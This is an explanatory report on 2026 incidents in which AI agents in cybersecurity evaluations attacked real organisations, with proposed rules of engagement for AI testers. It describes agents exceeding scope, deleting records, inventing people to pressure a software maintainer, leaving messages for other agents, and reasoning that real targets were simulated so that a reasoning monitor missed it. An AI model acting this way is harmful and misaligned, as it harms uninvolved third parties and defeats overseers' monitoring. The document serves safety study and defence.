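OpenAI made the first of these disclosures on 21 July. Its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents. It disclosed them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and urged other developers to make similar searches. Anthropic had missed some transcripts, and found a fourth incident in August while collecting material for METR. A wider scan of roughly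 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

All four incidents took place in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which an agent has to obtain secret data from a target machine. The same outside partner had built all the exercises. According to Anthropic's September report, the prompts included a statement that the models had no internet access, but did not specify which systems were in scope. In fact, a misconfiguration, which TechSpot attributes to a misunderstanding involving Anthropic, had left internet access open. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

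| Model | What it did | How it treated the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Repeatedly described it as simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
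| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations | Concluded that it was using a copy of the whole internet, then found its mistake and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had often called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. By September, it thought it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed from what the model wrote. It now also blamed the models' recklessness and their "biased reasoning", a tendency to read the evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue.

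The main evidence comes from reruns in which Anthropic edited what Mythos 5 could see and restarted it at various points in the transcript. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when given unambiguous proof that they were real. The research model stopped by itself in the original run but carried on in most reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

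In the UK AISI case, by contrast, the institute had opened the internet connection on purpose, to find out what the models could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on simulated networks. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task within the intended scope.

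In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only a vigilant person had prevented it.

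UK AISI was at first unsure how far the model had understood that its targets were real. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated tools and no internet access. On long tasks, a summary periodically replaces a model's record of its earlier work. The team added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 said more often that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope as more information was added. But when it resumed the task with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample.

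Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they stated, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, but its result is hard to interpret because it more often mentioned that it might be in a test, and it might act differently if it saw no sign of one. The experiments also can't show how often attacks would happen in ordinary use, since they all began from one unusual transcript.

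Anthropic published its own assessment the same day and concluded that Mythos 5 had engaged in severe overreach and dishonesty (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*).

Meta and Google have confirmed similar events. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Including OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI, this has happened at five organisations in a few months, so one evaluator's carelessness can't explain it.

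### Rules for a tester that may not know what is real

Human testers sign their rules of engagement and can lose their jobs or go to prison for ignoring them. An AI agent can't be held to them in this way, so whoever runs it has to make sure it stays within the limits.

Suppose a firm testing the payroll portal leaves an AI agent working overnight and tells it that the portal is a test copy. The agent finds an open connection to the bank that pays the salaries. A human tester would recognise the bank's name, check the rules and wait until somebody was awake. The agent might instead attack the bank, reasoning that a test copy would be connected only to a test bank, even though the firm never meant its description of the portal as permission.

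Several common clauses depend on the tester's judgement in this way:

| Clause | What it assumes about the tester | A version for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only the listed systems | Can tell what is on the list | The network blocks connections to everything else |
| Use only the agreed pretexts | Knows which people are real | The agent has no means of contacting anyone outside the exercise |
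| Stop in an emergency | Recognises an emergency | A monitor blocks the action, and a person on duty can cut the connection |
| Report whatever you achieved by the deadline | Can accept having failed | The agent has a command for giving up, and staff check beforehand that the task has a permitted solution |
| Warn the organisations affected | Knows whom the test has touched | The network records every outside address, and a named person contacts the owners |

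A written list of targets would still have been useful. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Written limits restrained Mythos 5 less. Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the edited summary, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. If that rate held, the chance of at least one attack in ten such situations would be about 72 per cent. The team notes that evaluators would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, where it might work better. Even so, Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards.

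Enforcing the scope through the network would have done more. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security firm Sophos, likewise treats the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as containment failures that long-established security practice could have prevented. But OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated, so an evaluator also needs a way to detect an escape.

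UK AISI had left the connection open because its agents needed to download tools, as a real attacker would. A list of permitted sites solves only part of this problem, because people use sites such as GitHub both to download programs and to submit changes to other people's programs. The network would have to let an agent read such a site without posting to it. UK AISI paused its riskiest tests after the incident and had resumed most of its testing by 1 October. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, before resuming, the institute tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and revised the design of its tests.

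In both the UK AISI and Anthropic incidents, the people who could have stopped the agents did not know at the time that they needed to. UK AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert, but that alert came on 28 July, three days after the agents' unsanctioned activity began. General security monitoring detected the activity from unusual network traffic, because nobody had built a monitor for the test itself. Anthropic took far longer to find the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January and came to light in August.

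A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning may not be enough. When Anthropic ran one on the transcripts afterwards, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour in its tests. An evaluator could add a much simpler check that ignores the agent's explanations and raises an alarm whenever the agent contacts an address outside the exercise.

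The Opus 4.6 case raises the opposite problem, because the agent tried to stop and couldn't. In a TLPT, testers who are stuck can ask for a leg-up, and testers who run out of time report how far they got. Anthropic's agents had an exercise they could not solve within its scope. A command for giving up would have been very easy to add. It would not have stopped every agent from going out of bounds, since some of UK AISI's agents did so even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

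Notifying third parties helps only after the event. UK AISI told GitHub before publishing its report, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and to inform the users it had contacted. Anthropic has notified everyone affected by its four incidents. Neither could have asked these people for permission beforehand, because nobody knew whom the agents would attack. Evaluators could at least send all outgoing traffic through addresses that identify it as a test and give a number to call. The maintainer who received the malicious code might then have found out where it came from.

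Responsibility for the damage is also unsettled. Ordinary rules of engagement can decide who pays if a test goes wrong, but they bind only the people who sign them, and the strangers in these cases hadn't. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in August that the incidents had raised questions about liability and what evaluators must disclose. Whatever the answer, an evaluator can't give permission to attack somebody else's computer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) therefore concludes that test environments must prevent harm even when models don't behave as expected.
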